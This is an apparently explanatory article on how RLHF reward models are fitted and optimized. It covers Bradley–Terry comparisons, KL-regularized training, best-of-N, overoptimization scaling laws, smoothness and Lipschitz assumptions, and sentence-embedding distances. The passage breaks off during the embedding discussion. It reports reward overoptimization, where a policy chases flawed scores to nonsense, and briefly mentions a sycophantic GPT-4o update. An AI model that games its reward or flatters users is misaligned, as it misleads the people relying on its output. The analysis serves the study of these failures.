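# Smoothness assumptions about reward models over text, and the overoptimization guarantees that survive without them

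## Reward models and what happens when they are optimized

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for the response. Developers use it in place of human judges, who are too slow and expensive to grade every response a language model produces in training. The developers collect a limited set of human judgements, train the reward model to reproduce them, and then optimize the language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

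Optimizing against a reward model may find responses with very high scores that may still be bad, because the scores were wrong. A theorem that some training method reaches a high score therefore does not show that the text is good. Showing that requires a further assumption about the reward model's errors.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The human judgements usually come as comparisons, since people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to put a number on one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard recipe. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, a labeller marks the better one, and the developers fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then

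P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other is preferred with probability 73%, and one that scores 3 points higher with probability 95%. Fitting chooses the network's parameters to maximize the probability of the labellers' actual choices, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winner of a comparison and y_l is the loser.

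These probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes none of them, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level. Rafailov and colleagues proved that such a shift, which may differ from prompt to prompt, does not affect the result of the usual optimization either.

Which responses the data cover matters much more. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, rewrote the fitting loss as a constant plus the average divergence between the true and fitted preference probabilities, taken over the pairs that the dataset compares. Pairs that never appear have zero weight. But if the Bradley–Terry formula holds, data that compare A with B and B with C also fix the difference between the scores of A and C. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives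 the classical condition for a fixed list of items, which is that enough comparisons determine all the scores, up to one constant, if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. A dataset that compares poems only with poems and programs only with programs fails this condition. Since a language model wrote the responses, the dataset contains the kind of text that model tends to write, and the scores on all other text depend on how the network extrapolates.

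### Policies, errors and regret

A policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before optimization. The KL divergence is the usual measure of how far an optimized policy π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare under π_ref.

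The true reward, r\*(x, y), is the quality the designers care about. The optimizer has no direct access to it and uses r instead. The reward error of a response is r(x, y) − r\*(x, y). Comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant for each prompt, so the error is well defined only after that constant is fixed, for example by making r and r\* agree on one ordinary response to each prompt.

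Two measures summarize these individual errors, and they can differ greatly. The average error is the mean of the squared reward error over responses drawn from the reference policy. The worst-case error is the largest absolute reward error over all possible responses. Suppose one response has probability one in a million under the reference policy and a reward error of 10. It adds 0.0001 to the average error, while the worst-case error is at least 10. Sampling can estimate the average error if someone can judge the true reward of the samples, but no feasible amount of sampling finds the worst-case error.

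Regret is the mean true reward of a comparison policy minus that of the policy optimization produced. Low regret is a strong claim when the comparison policy is the best one imaginable, but it means only that training did little harm when the comparison is the reference policy.

### Two ways of optimizing

Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged. It draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A response can be selected only if it is drawn, so no response becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

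The KL divergence of this procedure from the reference policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. This expression comes from ranking all responses by score and defining u as the share of the reference policy's probability that lies at or below a given response. If every response has negligible probability, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for one draw, and for the best of N draws it has density N·u^(N−1). The average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under that density is log N − (N − 1)/N. That is 1.4 nats for N = 10 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000, so the divergence grows slowly with N. Researchers commonly took the expression for the exact value until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the N draws rarely repeat a response. If there are only two responses, equally likely, the true divergence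 never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit.

KL-regularized training changes the model itself. It looks for the policy that maximizes the mean score minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, where λ is a positive number that sets the price of straying. The optimum has a closed form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one line. For any policy, the quantity to maximize equals λ·log Z(x) minus λ times the KL divergence of that policy from the one in the formula, and a KL divergence is smallest, namely zero, when the two are the same. Actual training falls short of this optimum. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, measured the best achievable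 trade-off between score and KL divergence on a safety task and a summarization task, and found common training algorithms well below it and best-of-N close to it.

A small example shows how the formula treats a reward model's mistake. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is mediocre, B is good, and C is rare nonsense that the reward model scores highest. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001. The reward model's scores are 0, 1 and 5, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −5. For λ = 1, the weights are 0.7, 0.299 · e = 0.813 and 0.001 · e⁵ = 0.148. Dividing by their sum, 1.661, gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.49 and 0.09. The other rows of the table come from the same calculation, except those for best-of-N, which come from the chance that C or B appears among the draws.

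| Policy | A | B | C | Mean score | Mean true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0 |
| λ = 2 | 0.581 | 0.409 | 0.010 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| λ = 1 | 0.421 | 0.489 | 0.089 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.883 | 4.51 | −4.33 | 5.79 |
| Best of 10 | 0.028 | 0.962 | 0.010 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.06 |
| Best of 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.368 | 0.632 | 3.53 | −2.79 | 4.15 |

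As λ falls, the mean score rises as intended, but the mean true reward rises a little and then collapses. At λ = 0.5, the regret relative to a policy that always answers B is 5.33. Yet the reward model would pass most tests. Its average error is 0.1, although its worst-case error is 10. Only about one in 500 test pairs drawn from the reference policy compares C with another response, and the model orders all the other pairs correctly.

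In this example, best-of-10 does much better than the exponential formula at any of the three values of λ. Best-of-10 uses only the order of the scores, so C has the same effect whether it scores 5 or 500, and C seldom appears in ten draws. The exponential formula also depends on the size of the scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed that the change in mean true reward exactly equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the true reward and exp(r/λ)/Z. When λ is small, the few responses with the largest scores dominate the exponential, so the change depends almost entirely on their true rewards.

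### The rise and fall of the true reward

Overoptimization means raising the reward model's score past the point where the true reward starts to fall. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization* that it differs from overfitting because the optimized model also scores better on new prompts, but the score is a flawed measure of the true reward.

The standard picture of overoptimization comes from an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels.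 They then optimized language models against the proxies, both by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The gain in gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-N and d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-N gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so the gold score began to fall later. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same effect, which makes KL divergence a poor measure for comparing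 the two methods. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning acted much like stopping it early. The penalty gave no better gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

If the reward model's error were independent of the true reward and both were normally distributed, selecting for a high score would always raise the true reward, though by less than the score suggests. The curve turns down, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to text unlike the proxy's training data, where the link between score and quality weakens. Their experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because it leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

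This gap can take the form of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. An update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, and Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when a supportive tone is weighted more heavily than accuracy.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) addresses how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, which had been unclear. Its mathematical model is deliberately pessimistic. Each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, so comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset. The gain in mean true reward then cannot exceed s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where s is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all responses that suit a given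 prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), allowing more KL divergence does not raise this bound, and more data raise it only slowly, since doubling the bound requires raising 2pM to about its fourth power.

They also repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew in line with √(log M), although log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They measured these gains on 128 prompts outside the training data, so the proxies had learned something that applied to responses outside the comparisons. The bleak model allows for this only if we assume that the responses that suit different prompts overlap.

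### From the texts that people check to the texts that optimization can reach

Every guarantee about RLHF faces the difficulty of knowing how far a reward model's accuracy on the responses people compared extends to other responses. A hundred thousand comparisons involve at most 200,000 responses. Language models build text from tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. The optimizer searches this much larger set for high scores, although people have checked the reward model only on the small one. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption that relates accuracy on the small set to accuracy on the large one, and researchers have proposed several.

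Smoothness in the policy's parameters means that a small change to the language model's parameters changes the mean score predictably. This helps to prove that training reaches a high score, but not that the score is right. Lipschitz continuity limits how much the scores of two similar texts can differ, so a check on one text would also cover texts similar to it. A certificate proves such a limit for one particular text without assuming it for others. Bounded scores limit how much the reward model can overrate any text. Light-tailed errors make large overestimates so rare under the reference policy that a very high score still indicates quality. Coverage means that the reference policy gives reasonable probability to the responses a better policy would favour. If the average error is small, the errors on those responses are then small too.

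## Smoothness in the policy's parameters

Most convergence proofs for RLHF assume smoothness in the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the language model that determine its probabilities. Here θ denotes the parameters, π_θ the resulting policy, and J(θ) the mean score of its responses. The gradient of J points in the direction in which J rises fastest. J is smooth with constant S if moving θ by a distance δ never changes this gradient by more than Sδ.

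Smoothness matters because training moves in finite steps, while a gradient describes J only nearby. A step of size η along the gradient satisfies

J(θ + η∇J(θ)) ≥ J(θ) + η(1 − ηS/2)·‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. With η = 1/S, every step raises J by at least ‖∇J‖²/(2S). If all scores lie between −R and R, J can rise by at most 2R in total, so among the first K steps there is at least one where ‖∇J‖² is no more than 4RS/K. Training therefore approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. That point may be the best policy, but it may also be a lesser peak or a flat spot.

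### The usual assumptions

Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, state the assumptions in their standard form. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. They assume that the gradient of log π_θ(y|x) with respect to θ has length at most G for all parameters, prompts and responses, and that this gradient is Lipschitz in θ with constant L. The literature calls this gradient the "score function", which is unrelated to the reward model's score. The usual third assumption, bounded reward, holds automatically for rewards of 0 and 1, but a learned reward model needs an explicit limit R.

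These conditions are older than RLHF. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) derives the smoothness of J from them, and *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) shows that limits on averages over the policy's actions are enough. Softmax policies, which turn a list of numbers into probabilities as language models do, can satisfy them, but the permitted range of parameters matters. In an example from *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026), the parameter θ is the probability of an action. The derivative of log θ is 1/θ, which grows without bound as θ approaches zero, so the example restricts θ to between α and 1 − α and obtains L = 1/α², which is 10,000 for α = 0.01.

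Suk and Duan claim that both conditions hold for transformers on any compact (closed and bounded) set of parameters, because softmax and the activation functions are smooth. They add that weight decay and gradient clipping keep the parameters within such a set during fine-tuning. The claim is correct if responses have a maximum length, because there are then finitely many texts, and for each one a continuous gradient is bounded on a compact set. It excludes activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU. The larger weakness is that the argument shows G and L exist but gives no values for them. They could be enormous, and nobody can use them to choose a step size without knowing how large they are.

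### Why jagged scores do no harm

The smoothness of J follows from these assumptions in a few lines. Fix a prompt and write J(θ) as the sum of π_θ(y)·r(y) over all responses. Only π_θ depends on θ. Since ∇π = π·∇log π, differentiating once gives

∇J = E[r(y)·∇log π_θ(y)],

where E is the average over responses drawn from π_θ. Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

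∇²J = E[r(y)·(∇²log π_θ(y) + ∇log π_θ(y)·∇log π_θ(y)ᵀ)].

The first matrix in the brackets has norm at most L, the second has norm at most G², and |r(y)| is at most R. So

S ≤ R(L + G²).

The derivation assumes nothing about how one text's score relates to another's. Suppose a coin toss fixed the reward model's score for each possible text at +1 or −1. Changing one comma would then reverse the score half the time. J would still satisfy the same bound as it would for the smoothest reward model with scores between −1 and 1, because a small change in θ only shifts a little probability between texts. *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this kind of smoothness for prompts and responses. With m samples, the same constants bound the sampling variance of its gradient estimates by 4R²G²/m, before noise is added to protect privacy.

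The policy's randomness smooths the objective. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) shows this for continuous actions, where the goal is a deterministic policy. It gives two alternative smoothness constants, one of which includes Lipschitz constants of the reward. The other doesn't need them, but it has the variance of the exploration noise in its denominator, so it grows without limit as the noise shrinks. A language model that always chose its most probable token would have the same problem, because a tiny change in θ could switch it to another response and make the score jump.

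### Longer responses

G and L describe whole responses, so they grow with response length. The log-probability of a response of T tokens is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. If the gradient of each token's log-probability has norm at most G₁ and Lipschitz constant at most L₁, then G can be as large as TG₁ and L as large as TL₁. Substituting these values gives S ≤ R(TL₁ + T²G₁²), a bound that grows with the square of the response length.

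A better bound uses the fact that the probabilities of the next token always sum to one. Their gradients therefore sum to zero, which means that the log-probability gradient of the next token averages to zero, whatever the text so far. Now take the component of the whole response's gradient in any fixed direction and square it. The result contains T squares, one per token, and a cross term for every pair of tokens. In each cross term the earlier token's gradient is already fixed when the model draws the later token, and the later token's gradient averages to zero, so the cross terms vanish on average. The T squares average at most TG₁² in total. The reward does not spoil the cancellation, because a square is never negative and |r| ≤ R can come out of the average before the expansion. Hence

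S ≤ RT(L₁ + G₁²).

If responses vary in length, their mean length can replace T. For responses of 1,000 tokens, the improvement reduces the multiplier of G₁² from a million to a thousand. Where that term dominates, the safe step size is a thousand times larger.

Suk and Duan prove more than convergence to a stationary point. Their analysis centers on the difference between the average log-probability gradient over correct responses and the average over incorrect ones. If the updates keep pointing far enough in that direction and the steps are small enough, the success rate on a prompt approaches 100%. The cancellation above fails for averages over correct responses alone, so they use a more delicate argument to recover linear growth in the length. They also show that the dependence on length is essentially unavoidable. In a problem they construct, every update points in a helpful direction,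 but a constant step size above a threshold that shrinks roughly as 1/T drives the success rate to zero. The incorrect responses in this problem are more varied than the correct ones, and a large step raises the probability of some of them too much. Suk and Duan consider the same imbalance plausible in real language models. Their result may also explain why GRPO, a popular training algorithm, stabilizes training by dividing each response's gradient by its length.

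### The effect of the KL penalty

The KL penalty acts as an extra reward of −λ·log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)), which depends on θ. Its magnitude grows without bound as π_θ(y) approaches zero, and it is also very large when π_θ favours a response that is extremely rare under π_ref. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) handles this by separately assuming that the penalized objective is smooth, with a constant that depends on λ and the reference policy.

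Differentiating the penalty twice gives an explicit constant. If the log-ratio never exceeds V in size, then

S ≤ (R + λV)(L + G²) + λG².

When training starts from the reference policy and stays within distance B of its parameters, V ≤ GB ≤ TG₁B. The bound then grows as T² even after accounting for the cancellation between tokens.

This worst case is too pessimistic, since responses that π_θ almost never produces have a huge log-ratio but almost no weight in the average. The function u·log(1/u) never exceeds 1/e, so the average absolute log-ratio under π_θ is at most the KL divergence plus 2/e (about 0.74). That sum can replace V in the formula. If a run starts at the reference policy and never lowers its objective, λ times the KL divergence also stays at most 2R, because the mean score cannot rise by more than 2R. The norm of the Hessian is therefore at most (3R + 0.74λ)(L + G²) + λG² at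 every point the run reaches. Even with the penalty, the proof does not depend on how scores vary between similar texts.

### Linear rewards and log-linear policies

Smoothness alone cannot rule out a poor stationary point, so researchers often restrict the problem to linear rewards and log-linear policies to prove convergence to the best policy. A linear reward is r(x, y) = ω·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d numbers, called features, that describe the prompt and response, and ω is a list of weights. A log-linear policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)), where ψ is also a fixed list of features. If ψ has length at most 1, the earlier constants no longer need to be assumed. The gradient of log π_θ is ψ minus its average, which has length at most 2, and the Hessian is minus the covariance matrix of ψ, which has norm at most 1. Together, these bounds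 give S ≤ 5R.

Linearity in the features does not make the reward smooth over texts either, since two nearly identical texts may have opposite features. If every text has its own feature, any reward is linear, so the assumption substantially restricts the reward only when the number of features, d, is far smaller than the number of texts.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use the same features for the reward and the policy. They set λ = 1 and consider policies proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(θ·φ(x, y)). If the true weights are θ\*, the gradient of the KL-regularized objective is

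∇J(θ) = Cov_θ(φ)·(θ\* − θ),

where Cov_θ(φ) is the covariance matrix of the features under π_θ, averaged over prompts. The gradient can vanish away from θ\* only if the features do not vary at all in the direction of θ\* − θ. Li and colleagues' strongest condition excludes this by requiring the covariance to be at least some σ > 0 in every direction. They prove that θ\* is then, with high probability, the only stationary point in a bounded region, provided the number of prompts exceeds

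(128C⁴/σ²)·(log(1/ρ) + d·log(432BC⁵/σ²)),

where C is the greatest length of a feature vector, B the radius of the region and ρ the permitted chance of failure.

The condition is hard to satisfy. The variances in d perpendicular directions add up to at most C², so σ is at most C²/d and the first factor is at least 128d². For d = 4,096, a common width for language models with several billion parameters, the theorem requires about 9 trillion prompts before multiplying by the logarithm. The condition can also hold only for a limited range of θ, because a policy with very large weights nearly always gives the same response, so its features hardly vary.

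Li and colleagues regard full coverage as unrealistic and offer a weaker condition, in which the data gradually cover the directions that occur. The resulting policy's shortfall then decreases as 1/√n for n prompts, up to logarithmic factors. But this result also assumes that the feature vectors of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent. A d-dimensional space contains at most d independent vectors, so a prompt could have only a few thousand possible responses, which is hard to reconcile with text. The paper also assumes that training uses the true rewards, which removes reward error from the problem.

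In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse SAIL, a method in which the policy keeps generating new pairs of responses for comparison. SAIL has no separate reward model. It treats β·log(π_θ/π_ref) as the reward, with β a positive constant, and trains the policy so that this reward ranks the winner of each comparison above the loser. They assume that the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π·∇log πᵀ, is at least some positive amount in every direction. For log-linear policies, this matrix is again the covariance matrix of the features.

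Even with this condition, they could guarantee that the original SAIL objective is concave, and so free of lesser peaks, only near the starting point. Their proof covers distances B from the initial parameters with βB below about 0.174. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, two responses' implied rewards can then differ by at most 0.35, which corresponds to preference probabilities between 41% and 59%. The guarantee therefore ends before the policy has learned any strong preference. Wu and colleagues remedy this with a second penalty, the KL divergence of the reference policy from π_θ, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. Its Hessian is the Fisher matrix, so a large enough penalty makes the objective concave throughout a chosen bounded set. It then satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition,

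‖∇J(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ·(J_max − J(θ)) for some μ > 0,

which means that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal value. Training converges exponentially fast to the optimum of the penalized objective, though the penalty also moves that optimum closer to the reference policy. For general differentiable policies, Wu and colleagues prove only that the original method approaches a stationary point.

One defense of the log-linear assumption is that it resembles freezing a network and retraining its last layer, which researchers have found can match full fine-tuning when the data change. The comparison is inexact for text. A language model with a trainable last layer is log-linear for each next token, whereas the theorem requires log-linearity over whole responses. Multiplying the token probabilities together does not in general produce such a policy, because each one has its own normalizing sum that depends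 on θ.

If the true reward is not linear in the features, these results no longer apply to it. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences for RLHF and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. When the true reward is linear with d features, the part of RLHF's regret that comes from having only n comparisons shrinks as √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound also contains a multiplier that grows when the compared responses barely differ in some feature direction, since the data then contain little information about the weight in that direction. When the true reward is not linear, RLHF has an additional error proportional to the distance between the true reward and its best linear fit. More comparisons do not reduce this error. DPO's additional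 error depends on how well log-linear policies can approximate the ideal policy, and the paper shows that developers can control this error through the strength of the KL penalty.

A simple example shows how large this error can be. Suppose the features record whether an answer is confident and whether it is correct, plus a constant. The designers want calibration, so confident correct answers and hesitant wrong ones should get a reward of 1, and the other two kinds should get 0. If all four kinds are equally common, the best linear fit gives every answer 0.5. The reward model then can't distinguish good answers from bad ones, however many comparisons it is trained on. Real reward models avoid this particular problem because training changes their features as well as their weights, but then the theorems for fixed features no longer apply.

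### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Smoothness limits how large a step is safe, but the speed of training also depends on the size of the gradient. Because ∇log π_θ(y) averages to zero under the policy, subtracting the mean score J from r(y) leaves the gradient unchanged, so ∇J = E[(r(y) − J)·∇log π_θ(y)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖∇J‖ is at most G times the standard deviation of the scores under the current policy. The objective is therefore almost flat when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy usually produces, even if it ranks them all correctly.

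Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this observation into a lower bound on training time. A small gradient at the start would not be enough, since the gradient might grow quickly. They proved that when the variance is low the higher derivatives are small too. Their theorem covers rewards between −1 and 1, policies that write token by token, and training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The time t needed to raise the mean reward on a prompt by γ satisfies

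t ≥ min{1 − e^(−γ/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3λ))} / (8T²D²) · v^(−1/3).

Here v is the variance of the reward model's scores under the initial policy, averaged over training prompts. T is the maximum response length, and D is the largest norm that the network's Jacobian reaches during training. The Jacobian measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. Without a KL penalty, the term with λ equals 1. Reducing v by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times larger. γ can be the increase in either the reward model's score or the true reward, so low variance delays both. The bound would weaken if D grew a lot during training, but Razin and colleagues rely on experiments to argue that this does not offset the effect of low variance in practice.

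They also proved, for policies with a separate parameter for every response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while training with one that misorders almost every pair can raise it quickly. The inaccurate model only has to score one good response very highly, provided the initial policy already produces that response reasonably often. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

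In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, for six passes over the prompts. A strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own responses and the rest between responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the differences between its scores. All the rewards were on the same scale.

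| Reward used in training | Variance under initial policy | Accuracy on policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

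After one pass, the variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28 with the gain in the true reward. This negative correlation is partly due to the deliberate inclusion of an accurate reward model with low variance, and Razin and colleagues caution that the relationship depends on which reward models one compares. The compressed reward produced much slower progress than less accurate models. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

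A second experiment used four public reward models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and language models with up to 3 billion. The best reward model depended on the language model. One 2-billion-parameter reward model had the highest variance for every initial policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. Multiplying all scores by a constant does not easily fix low variance, because it also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient, and in preliminary tests it did not change the pattern.

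### What convergence means

In the smoothness proofs, r can be any bounded function of the text. Convergence means that training approaches a stationary point of the mean score minus any KL penalty, or the optimum under stronger conditions such as PL. These results apply to the true reward only under a further assumption that connects it to r. In Suk and Duan's setting, the program that checks answers provides this connection, so a 100% success rate is only as reliable as that program. Li and colleagues assume that training uses the true reward, and Nika and colleagues obtain regret bounds by assuming that the true reward is linear or close to linear.

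Convergence is harmful in the earlier example with the rare nonsense response. If every response has its own parameter, the covariance formula above, with the scores divided by λ, shows that the optimal policy is the only stationary one. A training run that converges with λ = 0.5 therefore ends with a policy that mostly writes nonsense.

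## Lipschitz rewards and the choice of distance between texts

The convergence proofs hold even if a reward model scores two almost identical texts in opposite ways. A Lipschitz condition on the reward rules this out. Fix a prompt x and choose a distance d(y, y′) between responses. The reward is Lipschitz with constant L if

|r(x, y) − r(x, y′)| ≤ L·d(y, y′) for all responses y and y′.

The Lipschitz constant measures worst-case sensitivity, as Luo (2025) explains in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, so a single pair of texts can determine it. If the reward model has constant L_model and the true reward has constant L_true, the reward errors of two responses differ by at most (L_model + L_true) times the distance between them. Measuring the error of one response therefore bounds the error of any other. How useful this bound is depends on which texts count as close.

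### Four distances

Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length have different tokens. Inserting one token shifts everything after it, so adding "not" to the first line of a proof can change the token at almost every position. Edit distance avoids this by counting an insertion or deletion as one step. Both distances treat all substitutions alike, so replacing "large" with "big" adds as much distance as replacing it with "small".

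Token-embedding distance uses the vectors that represent tokens inside a language model. It is the Euclidean distance between two texts after joining each text's token vectors end to end. Replacing a token with one that has a similar vector therefore moves the text only a small distance. This distance suits analysis of the network itself, because the network computes with these vectors. But tokens that occur in similar contexts, such as the digits 3 and 4, tend to have similar vectors, so swapping one for the other may make a correct answer wrong while moving the text very little.

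Sentence-embedding distance uses a separate model to turn each whole text into one vector. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. If the vectors have length 1, the Euclidean distance between them is √(2(1 − cosine)). A complete rewording can be close to the original under this distance but is usually far from it under the other three.

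| Distance | Smallest distance between different texts | Constant that every score in [0, R] satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming | 1 | R |
| Edit | 1 | R |
| Token-embedding, equal lengths | δ, the smallest gap between two token vectors | R/δ |
| Sentence-embedding | may be 0 | none in general |

### Why every bounded score is Lipschitz in edit distance

The second row of the table has a one-line proof. Two different texts are at least one edit apart, so if all scores lie between 0 and R,

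|r(x, y) − r(x, y′)| ≤ R ≤ R·d(y, y′).

Under edit distance, every reward model with scores between 0 and R is Lipschitz, because two different texts are always at least one edit apart. This includes a model that scores each text by a coin toss. The same argument fails for functions of a real number, because two numbers can be arbitrarily close. A function that jumps from 0 to R at some point on the real line has no finite Lipschitz constant.

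The condition is therefore informative only when the constant L is well below R. If L = R/20, for example, it takes at least 20 edits to get from the worst score to the best. L is the largest change in score that a single edit can cause, because any text can be turned into any other by a series of edits, and the total change in score is at most the number of edits times that largest change. If one edit can take the score from top to bottom, then L = R.

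### Small edits that reverse the quality of a text

Such edits are easy to find for the true reward. Changing one digit makes a correct answer to a calculation wrong. A program that checks the answer returns 1 before the change and 0 after it, so this reward has the largest Lipschitz constant possible. Leaving out a "not" can also make a correct proof wrong. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, gives a medical example in which changing one word turns an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants who report chest tightness into an instruction to administer it.

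Paraphrases show the opposite pattern, with many edits and no change in quality. Frias measured the overlap between two texts as the number of tokens they share divided by the number of distinct tokens in either. Reversals written in the natural way had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful restatements had only about 0.06. Paraphrases do not violate a Lipschitz condition, which sets only an upper limit on how much the reward can change. But under edit distance they are so far apart that the limit tells someone who has checked an answer almost nothing about the same answer in other words.

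A smooth reward model also cannot be accurate when the true reward is this sharp. Suppose two responses are one edit apart and have true rewards R and 0. The model's scores differ by at most L_model, so its two absolute errors sum to at least R − L_model, and at least one of them is (R − L_model)/2 or more. With L_model = R/20, the worst-case error is at least 0.475R. A small Lipschitz constant may be realistic for a quality like readability, which one word rarely changes much, but not for correctness.

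### Negations and numbers in embedding space

Sentence embeddings would solve the problem if they put paraphrases close together and reversals far apart. Published measurements suggest that they often don't.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared a sentence about polar bear DNA and obesity with a close paraphrase and with its negation. The model gte-base-en-v1.5 gave a cosine similarity of 0.82 for the paraphrase and 0.94 for the negation. Eight of the nine models tested on this example put the negation closer, and the ninth rated the two equally close. Cao then ran the comparison on a standard dataset of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the first sentence was closer to its negation than to its partner in 52% of cases. For pairs rated above 0.8, the partner was closer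 in 77% of cases. Cao notes that the usual rating scale for similarity mainly reflects topic, and a negated sentence keeps its topic. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) also found a high similarity between a reference answer and its negation, using a larger model from the same family as gte-base-en-v1.5.

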